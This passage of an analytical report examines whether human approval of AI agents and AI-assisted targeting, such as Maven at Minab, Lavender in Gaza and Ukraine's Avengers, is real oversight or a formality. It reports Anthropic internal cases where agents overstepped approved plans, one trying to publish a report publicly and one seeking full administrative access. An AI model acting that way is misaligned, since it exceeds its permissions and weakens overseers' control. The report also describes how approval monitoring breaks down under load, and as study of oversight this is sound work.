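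The paper also describes a possible feedback loop, which could arise without anyone intending it. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on what users approve. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training will favour such summaries, which make it even easier to approve without thinking. Agents trained on a ruler's decisions would likewise learn what she lets through, which may differ from what she wants. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present the loop as a risk and have not shown that it has occurred.

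Users adapted to search engines and autocomplete, but adapting to approval requests from agents will probably be harder. The paper argues that a search engine returns something for the user to assess, while an agent asks her to authorise an act in the middle of a long plan, which demands much more of her attention. Some adaptation is already visible in the Claude Code data, where people responded to too many requests by turning most of them off. Whether this counts as coping depends on how many of the requests were worth reading.

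### When output doubles and nothing seems to break

The most encouraging evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026), which found that output doubled while merge and revert rates stayed flat. A merge rate is normally the share of proposed code changes that are accepted, and a revert rate is the share of accepted changes that are later undone.

This counts against the simplest pessimistic account, in which reviewers under load start approving everything. If they had, we would expect them to accept a larger share of changes, and if they had let in much more obviously broken code, their colleagues would have had to undo more of it. A doubled load might cause neither if reviewers had time to spare, because they could do the extra work without hurrying, though each change would wait longer.

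The flat rates are weaker evidence about the quality of the reviews. If output doubles and the revert rate stays constant, reviewers are accepting twice as many bad changes that later have to be undone. People can also revert only the mistakes they notice, so the rate can stay flat while the share of faulty changes rises. As an invented example, suppose that reviewers used to accept 800 changes a month, of which 40 were faulty, and that people found and reverted 16. Now they accept 1,600, of which 128 are faulty, and people find and revert 32. The revert rate is 2% in both cases, but the share of faulty changes has risen from 5% to 8%, and the number of undiscovered faults has risen from 24 to 96. The people who would notice the faults are often the ones now reviewing twice as much.

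A flat merge rate is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the proposed changes got worse while reviewers became less strict, or that neither changed, which is the simpler explanation and may well be right. Approval and reversal rates can't distinguish these possibilities, but planted errors can, so the experiment with 1,053 testers is more informative about attention despite its artificial setting. The two findings don't contradict each other. A code reviewer usually sees finished work, often after automated tests, and can start when she is ready, whereas a permission request interrupts someone who is trying to do something else.

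Mistakes in software are also unusually easy to undo, because there is generally an earlier version to go back to. A ruler who approves an arrest or a missile launch can't undo it that way, and if the victims can't complain, she may never get the information needed to calculate the rate.

### Better displays, bigger batches and plans

If people approve badly because requests are presented unhelpfully, engineers could improve the presentation. The drone experiment provides some support for this. The researchers judged the coloured timeline the best value of the four versions, because its users did at least moderately well on everything and made fewer wrong strikes than the table group or the veto group. But many people with the timeline looked at almost nothing else. They flew drones through danger zones that were plainly marked on the map beside it, and tried to fire at targets when the drone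 was somewhere else.

The prediction version produced the worst results at the higher tempo. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and kept asking headquarters to postpone a deadline until they got what they wanted. This may be a fault of one design, which did not limit the number of warnings or show how uncertain they were, but it does show that giving an approver more information can make her decisions worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that explanations can be wrong, and that people who see a recommendation before forming their own view tend to agree with it. They suggest making reviewers write down their own judgment first. That would help with the bias but use up review capacity, and there is some evidence that users dislike systems that make them think harder.

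Another proposal is to batch requests, so that an agent completes a sensible unit of work and presents it all at once. The approver can then see how the steps fit together, which she can't do when they arrive one at a time over an afternoon. Fewer interruptions should also reduce her fatigue. However, she reviews the batch after the agent has acted. She can discard edits to a document, but she can't unsend an email or recall a payment. Those actions still need a decision beforehand, so batching helps only with requests that can safely wait. A single bad item is also easier to miss in a large batch.

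Reviewing plans looks more promising, because people seem to pay attention to them. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Users usually have an opinion about a plan because it concerns what they want, while a permission request may involve a technical command they barely understand. The gap may overstate the difference in scrutiny, though, because agents may be wrong more often about what people want than about how to do it, and users can reject a plan just to ask for a small improvement.

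The bigger problem is that an agent can depart from an approved plan while carrying it out. In an example from Anthropic's internal use, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. Screening software stopped both. A person could reasonably have approved a plan to "upload the report" or "set up billing access". The danger came from steps the agents chose later, so an approver who reviews only plans also needs something to catch departures from them.

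Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi don't expect any single measure to be enough, and they propose combining many. Planting errors would help an organisation detect when its reviewers have stopped reading, though reviewers may learn to look for the planted errors instead of real problems, and the organisation could use the same records to spy on staff. Reviewers could take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep the skills they need to judge it. A second reviewer could check important decisions, and one shift could hand long-running work to the next. They also propose that the person who approves an output should not benefit from it.

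Most of the measures on the list are meant for an organisation with several reviewers. A ruler who insists on approving everything herself can take breaks, limit how many requests reach her and let someone plant errors among them, though people may be afraid to. She can't work in shifts or get an independent second opinion without sharing her authority. She also can't be separated from the benefits of what she approves, because the agents are pursuing her goals.

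## What has human approval amounted to in AI-assisted targeting?

Armed forces work in shifts, employ specialists and usually need more than one person to agree before a strike. A lone approver cannot use these safeguards. If approval has become a formality even in armed forces, a ruler working alone is unlikely to do better. The evidence from Iran, Gaza and Ukraine is patchy because most people who have described how approval worked are anonymous and the governments involved have published little.

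### Maven in the war with Iran

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It combines more than 150 kinds of data, and officers use it to pick targets and coordinate operations. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) reports that Maven ran Anthropic's Claude in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran and helped to generate and prioritise targets.

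The war began on 28 February. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies on anonymous officials, some of them involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an opinion piece that argues for binding rules on autonomous weapons, reports that the United States and Israel together claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days. It says this is more than were hit in the first six months of the bombing campaign against ISIS.

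Each target passed through the military's "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to firing at it. These steps have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven is now used between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how well they fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. That figure does not include the time lawyers and commanders took afterwards.

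Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), which conducted the strikes. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports his position that AI systems helped staff process large amounts of information, while humans kept the final authority over what to strike and when. Bloomberg's account does not name an individual approver or give the number of people who approved targets.

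### The school at Minab

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Bloomberg reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school's land had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps military compound. By 2017, walls separated it from the compound, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and a football pitch. The US targeting database still listed the site as military at the time of the strike.

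The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an American analyst had noticed the change and wrote remarks about it in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Other people reviewed the building several more times in the following years, and nobody updated the entry. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times finding that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless the officials had a poorer picture or didn't recognise what it showed.

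It is still unclear how much AI contributed. Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information, but could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for signs that a human reviewer missed something. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies.

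Politicians have gone further than the evidence in both directions. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* quotes a letter from House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia that cites Minab as an example of AI misuse. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had any part in targeting in Iran, and that she needed to know for a fact, according to *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI* by ABNA24, an Iranian news agency with an interest in the subject. Her first remark is hard to reconcile with Cooper's description of how his staff used AI. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon has not released its report, which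 investigators submitted in April.

Petraeus is probably right, but that settles very little. The people who approved the strike saw a site that their own records described as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and they could still have approved it after an hour with the same records. Even in peacetime, without a thousand other targets waiting, analysts looked at the building several times and did not correct the entry.

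Haste probably mattered too. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which officials told Bloomberg left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had also cut most of its civilian harm teams, whose work includes mapping where civilians are and suggesting less dangerous ways to strike. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams examined the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve them. Their reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. A review might also have missed the school, but the reviewers would at least have checked for civilians.

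### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure for how long an approval takes comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. He wrote that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that roughly one in ten identifications was wrong. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

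Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, quote two officers in an essay on military AI (Hill and Gerras 2026). One recalls handling dozens of targets a day, spending 20 seconds on each, and having "zero added value as a human". The other describes a list that never ended, with another 36,000 targets always waiting.

The Israeli military rejected the report, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The first two claims contradict the sources. The third describes what the rules require, and officers may well have ignored the rules. Outsiders cannot check either account, and the six officers may have described habits that were common in their own units but rarer elsewhere.

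If the officers' account is accurate, the army, or the officers themselves, had probably decided that a longer look wasn't worth the time, so overload alone doesn't explain the 20-second reviews. One officer said the practice saved a lot of time. If "dozens" means 50 targets a day, reviewing them takes 17 minutes at 20 seconds each and a little over four hours at five minutes each, which is a heavy load but possible for someone whose main job is approval. Checking the backlog of 36,000 names for five minutes each would take 3,000 hours, or about 38 days for ten officers each reviewing for eight hours a day, and an army at war for many months could have found ten officers.

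### Too few people in Ukraine

Ukraine's problem looks more like a real shortage of reviewers. Avengers can identify 12,000 assets a week, and reviewing them at five minutes per asset would take twenty-five people, who are hard to find. The Cipher Brief reports that frontline units are at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. People who can recognise a camouflaged vehicle in drone footage are presumably among those in shortest supply at the front.

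When weapons were scarcer, commanders had to turn down some targets, since an officer with ten shells has to choose which ten targets to hit. Attack drones now cost as little as $400, and in 2025 Ukraine set aside $2.8 billion for them. At $400 each, that would buy seven million drones, while Avengers would identify about 624,000 assets a year if it always ran at its maximum rate. Many drones cost more and many miss, so the actual surplus is much smaller. But as weapons get cheaper, commanders have less reason to turn a target down, and more of the filtering falls to whoever validates the list.

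Ukrainian officials say Avengers filters information for people and does not replace their judgment. People still validate targets, allocate munitions and manage the risk of escalation. The Cipher Brief asks when this validation becomes a fiction, and says rubber-stamping has already occurred in Gaza. It does not give the number of Ukrainian validators, the time they take or the share of targets they reject. The Ukrainian case shows that the volume is large and the people are few, but it leaves open whether the checking has become perfunctory.

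### Estimating the seconds

Anyone can estimate how long each target gets by dividing the reviewers' total reading time by the number of reviews they must do:

seconds per review = (reviewers × hours each spends reading × 3,600) / (targets × reviews per target)

Only the target counts in the table below come from public reports. The number of reviewers, their hours and the number of people who review each target are assumptions.

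| Case | Targets | Reviewers (assumed) | Reading hours each (assumed) | Reviews per target (assumed) | Time per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, large staff, three days | 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 5 | 9 minutes |
| Iran, small staff, one day | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 36 seconds |
| Iran, one commander, three days | 1,000 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 54 seconds |
| Ukraine, one week | 12,000 | 25 | 20 | 1 | 2.5 minutes |

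The estimates assume that staff spend half their working hours reading, out of a ten-hour day in Iran and a forty-hour week in Ukraine, with the rest left for meetings, messages and meals. For the same 1,000 targets, the estimated time per target ranges from 36 seconds to nine minutes, depending on guesses about the staff. So a high target count doesn't prove that approval was hasty. Centcom's staff drew up the opening list before the war started, so dividing the first 24 hours by 1,000 targets, which gives 86 seconds each, doesn't show how long each target was reviewed.

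The real time per target is lower for two reasons. Reviewers also read the targets they reject, so if they rejected half, they reviewed 2,000 and had half as long for each. The busiest stage also limits how much attention a target gets. In the large staff, forty-nine people might read carefully while a single commander who signs everything has less than a minute per target.

Public staffing figures show that Centcom's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten members to one. If each person spent 15 hours on the list, ten members could have given every target nine minutes, while the one remaining member could have given each 54 seconds.

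The formula can also be used to calculate how many reviewers a force needs. Suppose it strikes 1,000 targets a day and wants five people to spend five minutes each on every target. If each reviewer reads for five hours a day, it needs about 83 of them. A command that can organise 1,000 strikes a day can surely find that many, provided its leaders want the review and allow time for it. A large military can therefore keep up with the volume of targets by adding money and people, which a lone approver can't do.

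### The argument over the final decision

Senior officials have long responded to worries about AI by promising that a human decides. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, said, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." Cooper's statement about Iran is similar. Nothing in the public reporting contradicts either statement, and The New Indian Express notes that no available account establishes that an AI system chose by itself to attack the school.

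Their critics mostly accept this but object that it proves too little. The dispute came before Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that examines human rights issues. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses argued an approval button does not prove that a person is in control. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and a university ethics centre, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. The witnesses' point is logically correct, since an officer can press the button without looking. How often officers do so is a factual question, and the panel did not include the people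 who have the data.

Hill and Gerras argue that it would happen often because AI increases the number and complexity of decisions while human speed stays the same, so requests pile up in front of the people who must decide. Those people can ask for help, but in intense fighting everyone needs help. They can give up, but military culture discourages that. Or they can improvise. Some will bundle many small AI recommendations into one approval, some will accept whatever the AI proposes, and some will change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Bundling matters particularly because it looks respectable. An officer who approves a package of 40 strikes has formally consented to each, but the AI has chosen the contents, so the officer is closer to a supervisor on the loop.

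Hill and Gerras's evidence that overload has these effects is the two quotations from Gaza and a comparison with a television comedy in which factory workers hide the chocolates they can't wrap in time. The only research they describe, by Shane Schweitzer and others, found that people judged job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm, not a human analyst, had selected them, but it did not study overload. The mechanism is still believable because the drone studies and the Claude Code figures show similar habits, including the unauthorised shortcuts. Hill and Gerras conclude from it that keeping people in the middle of a fast system mostly makes the system worse, rather than that people should have more time. They also think that AI systems able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable.

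That conclusion assumes that the people deciding can't take more time, which is true in the middle of a missile attack. But at the opening of the Iran war, the United States had some choice about when to strike and how many targets to include in the first wave. Speed had a military purpose, since planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Even so, someone decided against a somewhat smaller first wave, which would have allowed more time for each target.

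Other writers reject the slogan "human in the loop" without wanting to remove the human. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the phrase creates a false sense of security. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because the computer flies it better, but who are still responsible. Kahn wants armed forces to rely on testing, training and rules about responsibility. A catapult launch is a favourable example, though, because the task is the same every time and everyone knows within seconds whether it worked. In targeting, it may not be clear until long after a strike whether a building was still a barracks.

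Summers also thinks current oversight can't survive at machine speed, and he wants allied governments to agree in advance which judgments must remain human. He draws on British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still alienate a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement. No fixed rule settles whether a strike is wise, so he thinks human time is best spent on that question. This seems the most useful proposal in the debate for an overloaded approver, although the failure at Minab came earlier, over the basic fact of what the building was.

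Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy. The rise in deaths doesn't by itself show that Maven was the cause, since the United States also cut its civilian harm teams and fought a new war. According to Hehir, when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Unless the Pentagon can identify which strikes involved AI, it can't compare them with the others, so evidence on whether AI has made targeting better or worse may be hard to get.

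### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, was last updated in 2023. Its standard, as Kahn describes it, is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require a human in the loop for every shot. It allows weapons to select and attack targets under human supervision when there is too little time for anything else, such as when many drones or missiles attack a base at once.

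"Appropriate" is flexible enough that an officer who thinks for ten seconds and one who thinks for an hour could both claim to meet the standard. The directive also concerns weapons with autonomous functions, whereas Maven proposes targets to people who then order a strike with an ordinary missile. So an operation like the one that hit Minab can satisfy the directive because a person gave the order.

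International law sets a stricter test, and UN investigators concluded that the United States failed it by not doing "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target. They also found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report. Under that test, a person's approval does little to justify a strike if they could have checked the site and didn't.

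The policy may soon loosen. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from Iran. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that the Pentagon had asked to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys uncrewed systems in large numbers, from $225 million to $55 billion. In June, President Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). News reports up to the autumn mention no replacement for the directive.

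### One approver instead of a staff

A ruler who approved strikes personally would face the same volume of targets with none of the staff. If she spent ten uninterrupted hours reviewing 1,000 targets, she would have 36 seconds for each. If she took six minutes on each, as she does with other requests, she would need ten such days, and many of the targets would have moved by then.

She would also lack the specialists. In the traditional chain, one person reads the image, another knows the law and another knows what the strike is for. A lone approver must do all of this herself or rely on a summary, which was the problem at Minab. The file there listed a Revolutionary Guard facility, and someone who studied it carefully for six minutes would have approved the strike in good faith. The information that could have saved the school was in the notes of an analyst outside the approval chain. Large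 organisations are slow partly because many people see different things, and they sometimes fail to use what those people know, as the US military did here. A ruler who replaced those people with AI systems would depend on the systems to look for evidence against their own proposals. Palantir's new function suggests that software can do some of that, but she couldn't tell from a request how thoroughly the software had searched.

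In Iran, the political leadership set the pace and the military staff had to keep up. Officers in that position can at least warn that they don't have enough time, even if nobody listens. When the same person sets the deadline and gives the approval, nobody else is in a position to object.

The White House demanded an assault, and the armed forces chose the targets. A ruler with AI systems could likewise approve a whole campaign with a single decision in an afternoon, leaving somebody or something else to decide which buildings to hit.

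## When does waiting for approval cost more than it saves?

The planners of the first strikes on Iran wanted to hit before Iranian forces could respond, which left less time for review. Speed can matter a great deal in war, so waiting for approval can do serious harm. Some military writers conclude that a force that removes the human from the decision will beat one that doesn't.

### The argument from tempo

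The argument goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described any contest as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. Military writers call this the OODA loop. For example, a network defender notices odd traffic, concludes that someone has broken in, decides to disconnect the affected computer, and disconnects it.

*Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), on Slightly East of New, a website about Boyd's work, reproduces charts in which he wrote that the way to win is to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better, to get inside their cycle. Someone inside an opponent's cycle acts again before the opponent has finished responding to the last move. The opponent's picture of the situation is then always out of date, and the resulting confusion causes much of the damage.

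A contributor to The Cipher Brief argues that software can cut the time for observing and orienting almost to zero, but the decision cycle still runs at human speed as long as a human decides. A rival who lets the machine decide as well could be faster by orders of magnitude.

How much removing human approval speeds up a response depends on how long the other steps take. If software needs ten seconds to detect an intrusion and cut off a computer, and a person takes five minutes to approve, removing the person makes the response 31 times as fast. If an air strike takes eight hours to prepare and fly, removing the same five minutes saves about 1%. So speed is a strong reason to remove the approver when approval takes up most of the cycle, but a weak one when people and machines must cross long distances.

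Boyd would probably have rejected the claim that "the shorter OODA loop always wins". INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, complains that people reduce his work to this. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a contest in which side B has the faster cycle, but side A understands what B is thinking and so controls the pace. A wins unless B can use its speed to recover the initiative. By this reasoning, a fast system that misreads the situation may just make mistakes sooner.

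Two employees of Scale AI, which sells AI to the armed forces, predicted in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that commanders who once had time to decide will have to do so in seconds. But in the battle they imagine, robot dogs guarding a command post speed up the detection of anyone who approaches, and a company commander still decides how to respond.

### Cyber attacks, missiles and a five-second minimum

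The best case for removing the human is in cyber defence. An article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. The average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028.

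AI tools have started to write fixes for the flaws they find, but a person usually has to approve each one. An hour's wait for approval mattered little when attackers needed a month to exploit a flaw, but if they need only a minute, they can attack before anyone has read the request. The shortest times are forecasts, though, and most organisations will have longer than the tracker shows because it records the first attack anywhere. A company that takes a week to test and install a fix also gains little from approving it instantly.

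In missile defence, no one proposes that a person approve each interception, because the speed of the incoming weapon limits the time to respond. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US policy group ARI, notes that the systems that protect tanks from rocket-propelled grenades act within milliseconds, and those that intercept rockets and mortar shells act within seconds.

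However, ARI analyst Jacqueline Viteznik wants US law to require at least five seconds between the machine's recommendation and the shot in attacks on people, ships, aircraft and other platforms. She bases this on studies of drivers who take back control from a self-driving car. In less than about three seconds they can't form even a minimal picture of the road, and their awareness improves little after seven. She also cites combat research in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made it harder to identify targets. Commanders could waive the minimum, and defences against incoming weapons would be exempt.

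Viteznik raises the objection that if China or Russia lets machines fire immediately, a five-second delay could lose an engagement. She replies that US systems already work with delays in data and communications, and that fast air defences such as Aegis leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene. The exemptions remove many of the cases where five seconds would be fatal, but the objection still applies when, for example, two warships come within range of each other.

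Five seconds also leaves little time for review. A driver who looks up already knows what a road is, while an officer has to work out whether a building is still a barracks. The officers who described Lavender said they spent 20 seconds on a name and still added nothing. Viteznik's example is the British Tornado that a US Patriot battery shot down in 2003. The operator had less than ten seconds, which may have been longer than her five-second minimum but was still too short. Viteznik doesn't claim that five seconds would have saved the aircraft. A five-second delay wouldn't matter in most strikes, but the rule could make a glance look like a judgment.

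### A break-even test

A simple inequality shows when approval is worth the wait:

chance of a machine error × chance the reviewer catches it × harm avoided > cost of the delay

Suppose that 2% of an AI system's proposals are wrong, the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, and each one caught avoids 100 units of harm. Review then prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 unit of harm per proposal. Every proposal has to wait, so review is worthwhile if the average wait causes less than one unit of harm.

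Suppose each minute of waiting loses 0.05 units, and requests queue as they did for the ruler who needed six minutes for each. An overloaded reviewer either keeps people waiting or catches fewer problems, and either can reverse the answer to whether approval is worth waiting for.

| Reviewer | Share of errors caught | Value of review | Average wait | Cost of the wait | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
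| Careful, 5 requests an hour | 50% | 1.00 | 12 minutes | 0.60 | Yes |
| Careful, 9 requests an hour | 50% | 1.00 | 60 minutes | 3.00 | No |
| Hurried (3 minutes each), 9 an hour | 25% | 0.50 | 5.5 minutes | 0.27 | Yes |
| Hurried and tired, 9 an hour | 5% | 0.10 | 5.5 minutes | 0.27 | No |

The 5% in the last row is roughly the share of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused after fifty or more requests. The other figures are invented. The third row shows a limit to Naito's advice to keep up the standard of review and let the backlog grow. When each minute of delay adds to the loss, a quick review may be better than a careful one an hour later.

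The overloaded reviewer should review fewer requests. At the costs in the table, a careful reviewer with five requests an hour should review any proposal whose failure would cost more than 60 units. For the hurried and tired reviewer, the threshold is about 270 units.

Reviewers can also fail when they aren't rushed. The contributor to The Cipher Brief describes a Microsoft programme in which engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems, while less skilled "digital escorts" in the United States entered the changes for them. The escorts often didn't understand what they were entering, so they had almost no chance of catching an error and any delay was wasted. At Minab, too, more time with the same file would not have revealed the school.

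Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that overriding a machine at the last moment is least reliable in combat, because the operator has no more information than the system and much less time to process it. He would rather have people watch for signs that the whole system is failing. He also stresses that an operator can err by letting a bad strike through or by stopping a good one.

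The inequality leaves out the second kind of error, refusing good proposals. If the careful reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of good proposals, and each refusal loses 20 units, the average loss is about 0.4 units per proposal. That cuts the value of her review from 1 unit to about 0.6, so even at five requests an hour it only just makes up for the loss from the 12-minute wait.

Approval is less valuable when machines make fewer errors, other things being equal. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the review is worth 0.1 units instead of 1. But someone has to estimate that rate, and rare disasters are the hardest errors to estimate. The answer also depends on whose harm counts. A ruler who cares only about threats to her own position might reasonably, from her point of view, let thousands of arrests proceed without review but insist on approving every promotion in the palace guard.

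### Deadlines and reversibility

The Cipher Brief piece also criticizes a blanket "human in the loop" rule for treating reversible and irreversible actions alike. Sorting decisions by how long they can wait and how easily someone can undo them shows where approval is hard to fit in.

| Time available | Fairly easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Cutting an infected computer off a network | Shooting down an incoming missile |
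| Minutes to hours | Closing an airport | Committing the army's reserves |
| Days | Suspending an official | Bombing another country's missile sites |
| Weeks or more | Changing a tax rate | Starting a war by choice |

A machine can take quick, reversible actions without waiting for approval, and a person can check them afterwards. When an action is slow and irreversible, a person has time and good reason to check it beforehand. Deciding whether to wait is difficult when an action is both urgent and irreversible.

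Very little government activity belongs in the top row. Budgets, laws, appointments, contracts, prosecutions and treaties take weeks or months, and even an urgent arrest or troop movement usually allows minutes or hours. Nearly all decisions that take seconds are responses to something already under way, such as an incoming weapon, a cyber attack or a fault in the power grid. The gravest exception among decisions that reach heads of state personally is nuclear launch under attack, which may allow only minutes.

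The need for speed therefore gives a ruler a strong reason to let machines decide, but only in a narrow set of cases. Her larger problem is that a decision due within a week might miss its deadline while it waits in her queue. Rivals could shorten some deadlines by acting faster, but their speed doesn't affect others, such as how long a prosecution can wait.

### The armoured reserves on 6 June 1944

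The best-known case of a ruler's consent arriving late is the German response to the Allied landings in Normandy. *German Defense Measures, 1944*, from the US Army's official history, notes that if Germany had defeated the landings, it might have freed as many as fifty divisions to fight the Soviet Union.

Germany had ten armoured or motorised divisions in France. Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who commanded the army group in the north, wanted them near the beaches because he expected Allied aircraft to wreck anything that had to travel far. General Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg, who commanded the armour, wanted to hold it back for one large counter-attack. Their superior, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, did not settle the matter, so Hitler did. He gave three divisions to Rommel, sent three to southern France, and put four in a reserve that in practice could move only with his consent. Showalter,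 in *The Convenient Opponent*, blames Rundstedt for leaving the decision to Hitler, and adds that a divided reserve was close to what Rundstedt had long wanted.

Allied paratroops began landing soon after midnight on 6 June. According to *Normandy*, a chapter of the Canadian official history, Rundstedt's headquarters asked the high command at 4:45 a.m. to release the reserve. The headquarters had already alerted three of the divisions and ordered one of them, the 12th SS Panzer, to probe towards the parachute landings. General Alfred Jodl refused the request, and officers in France later said that he also stopped all movement. *Behind Enemy Plans* (Podliska, Hecox and Sagun, 2021) gives a slightly different sequence, in which Rundstedt ordered two divisions forward at 2:30 and the high command cancelled the order at about 6:30, as the first troops were reaching the beaches.

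Consent reached the headquarters in France at about three in the afternoon, ten hours after the request. By then the morning cloud had cleared (Hodge, 2010, *The Panzer Controversy*), and Allied aircraft could attack anything on the roads. An officer of the 12th SS said he spent eight hours on the way to Caen, four of them in ditches. Part of the division went into action the next afternoon and drove a Canadian brigade's leading troops back more than two miles. The Canadians needed a month to regain the ground.

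Historians disagree about how much of this was due to Hitler. The Christian Science Monitor's *D-Day June 6, 1944* repeats the familiar account that he was asleep and that his lie-in was a "tremendous error". Showalter says he was awake early, as did Hitler's valet. The Canadian history says the high command's operations staff could not form a considered opinion of the landings until 10 a.m., so waking him might not have produced an answer.

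Showalter and Hodge put more weight on uncertainty. An Allied deception had persuaded German intelligence that there were 89 Allied divisions in Britain, when there were 47, and that the main landing would come near Calais. Generals at every level feared committing their tanks to a diversion. This is the best defence of the delay, because sending the reserve to the wrong place would have been a disaster. But Hitler had much the same reports as Rundstedt, so he had little chance of catching an error that Rundstedt had missed. The ten-hour delay also did not resolve the doubt, since German intelligence was still predicting another landing that night.

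It is also unclear whether an earlier release would have changed the battle. Podliska and colleagues stress that cloud still hid movement when the high command cancelled the order. But in The National WWII Museum's *The Reception*, the historian Robert Citino describes Allied fighter-bombers pinning down another German force near Bayeux before noon, so the cover might have lasted only a few hours. He thinks the Allies were so much stronger that it made no difference whether Hitler slept in. Showalter reports Stephen Ambrose's argument that tanks near the coast would also have faced naval gunfire.

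The 21st Panzer, the only armoured division near the beaches, was also delayed all morning, although it did not need Hitler's consent. It belonged to Rommel's army group, and Rommel was at home for his wife's birthday. By Citino's account, the local corps commander had to negotiate by radio with Rommel's chief of staff and got control of the division only at noon. The division then took three hours to get through Caen and attacked at 4:20 p.m.

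Podliska and colleagues clear Hitler and blame the naval and air commanders in the west, who had kept their forces in port or on the ground. But they judge each man by whether he carried out his assigned duties, and a ruler can carry out his duties and still delay everyone else. Most likely, two divisions lost a few hours of useful cloud cover while waiting for consent, which made the Allied position somewhat safer but did not decide the battle.

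### Thirteen days in October 1962

On 14 October 1962, a US spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy and his advisers, who at first leaned towards air strikes, spent most of a week weighing alternatives before he announced a naval blockade. The crisis ended after thirteen days, when the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles.

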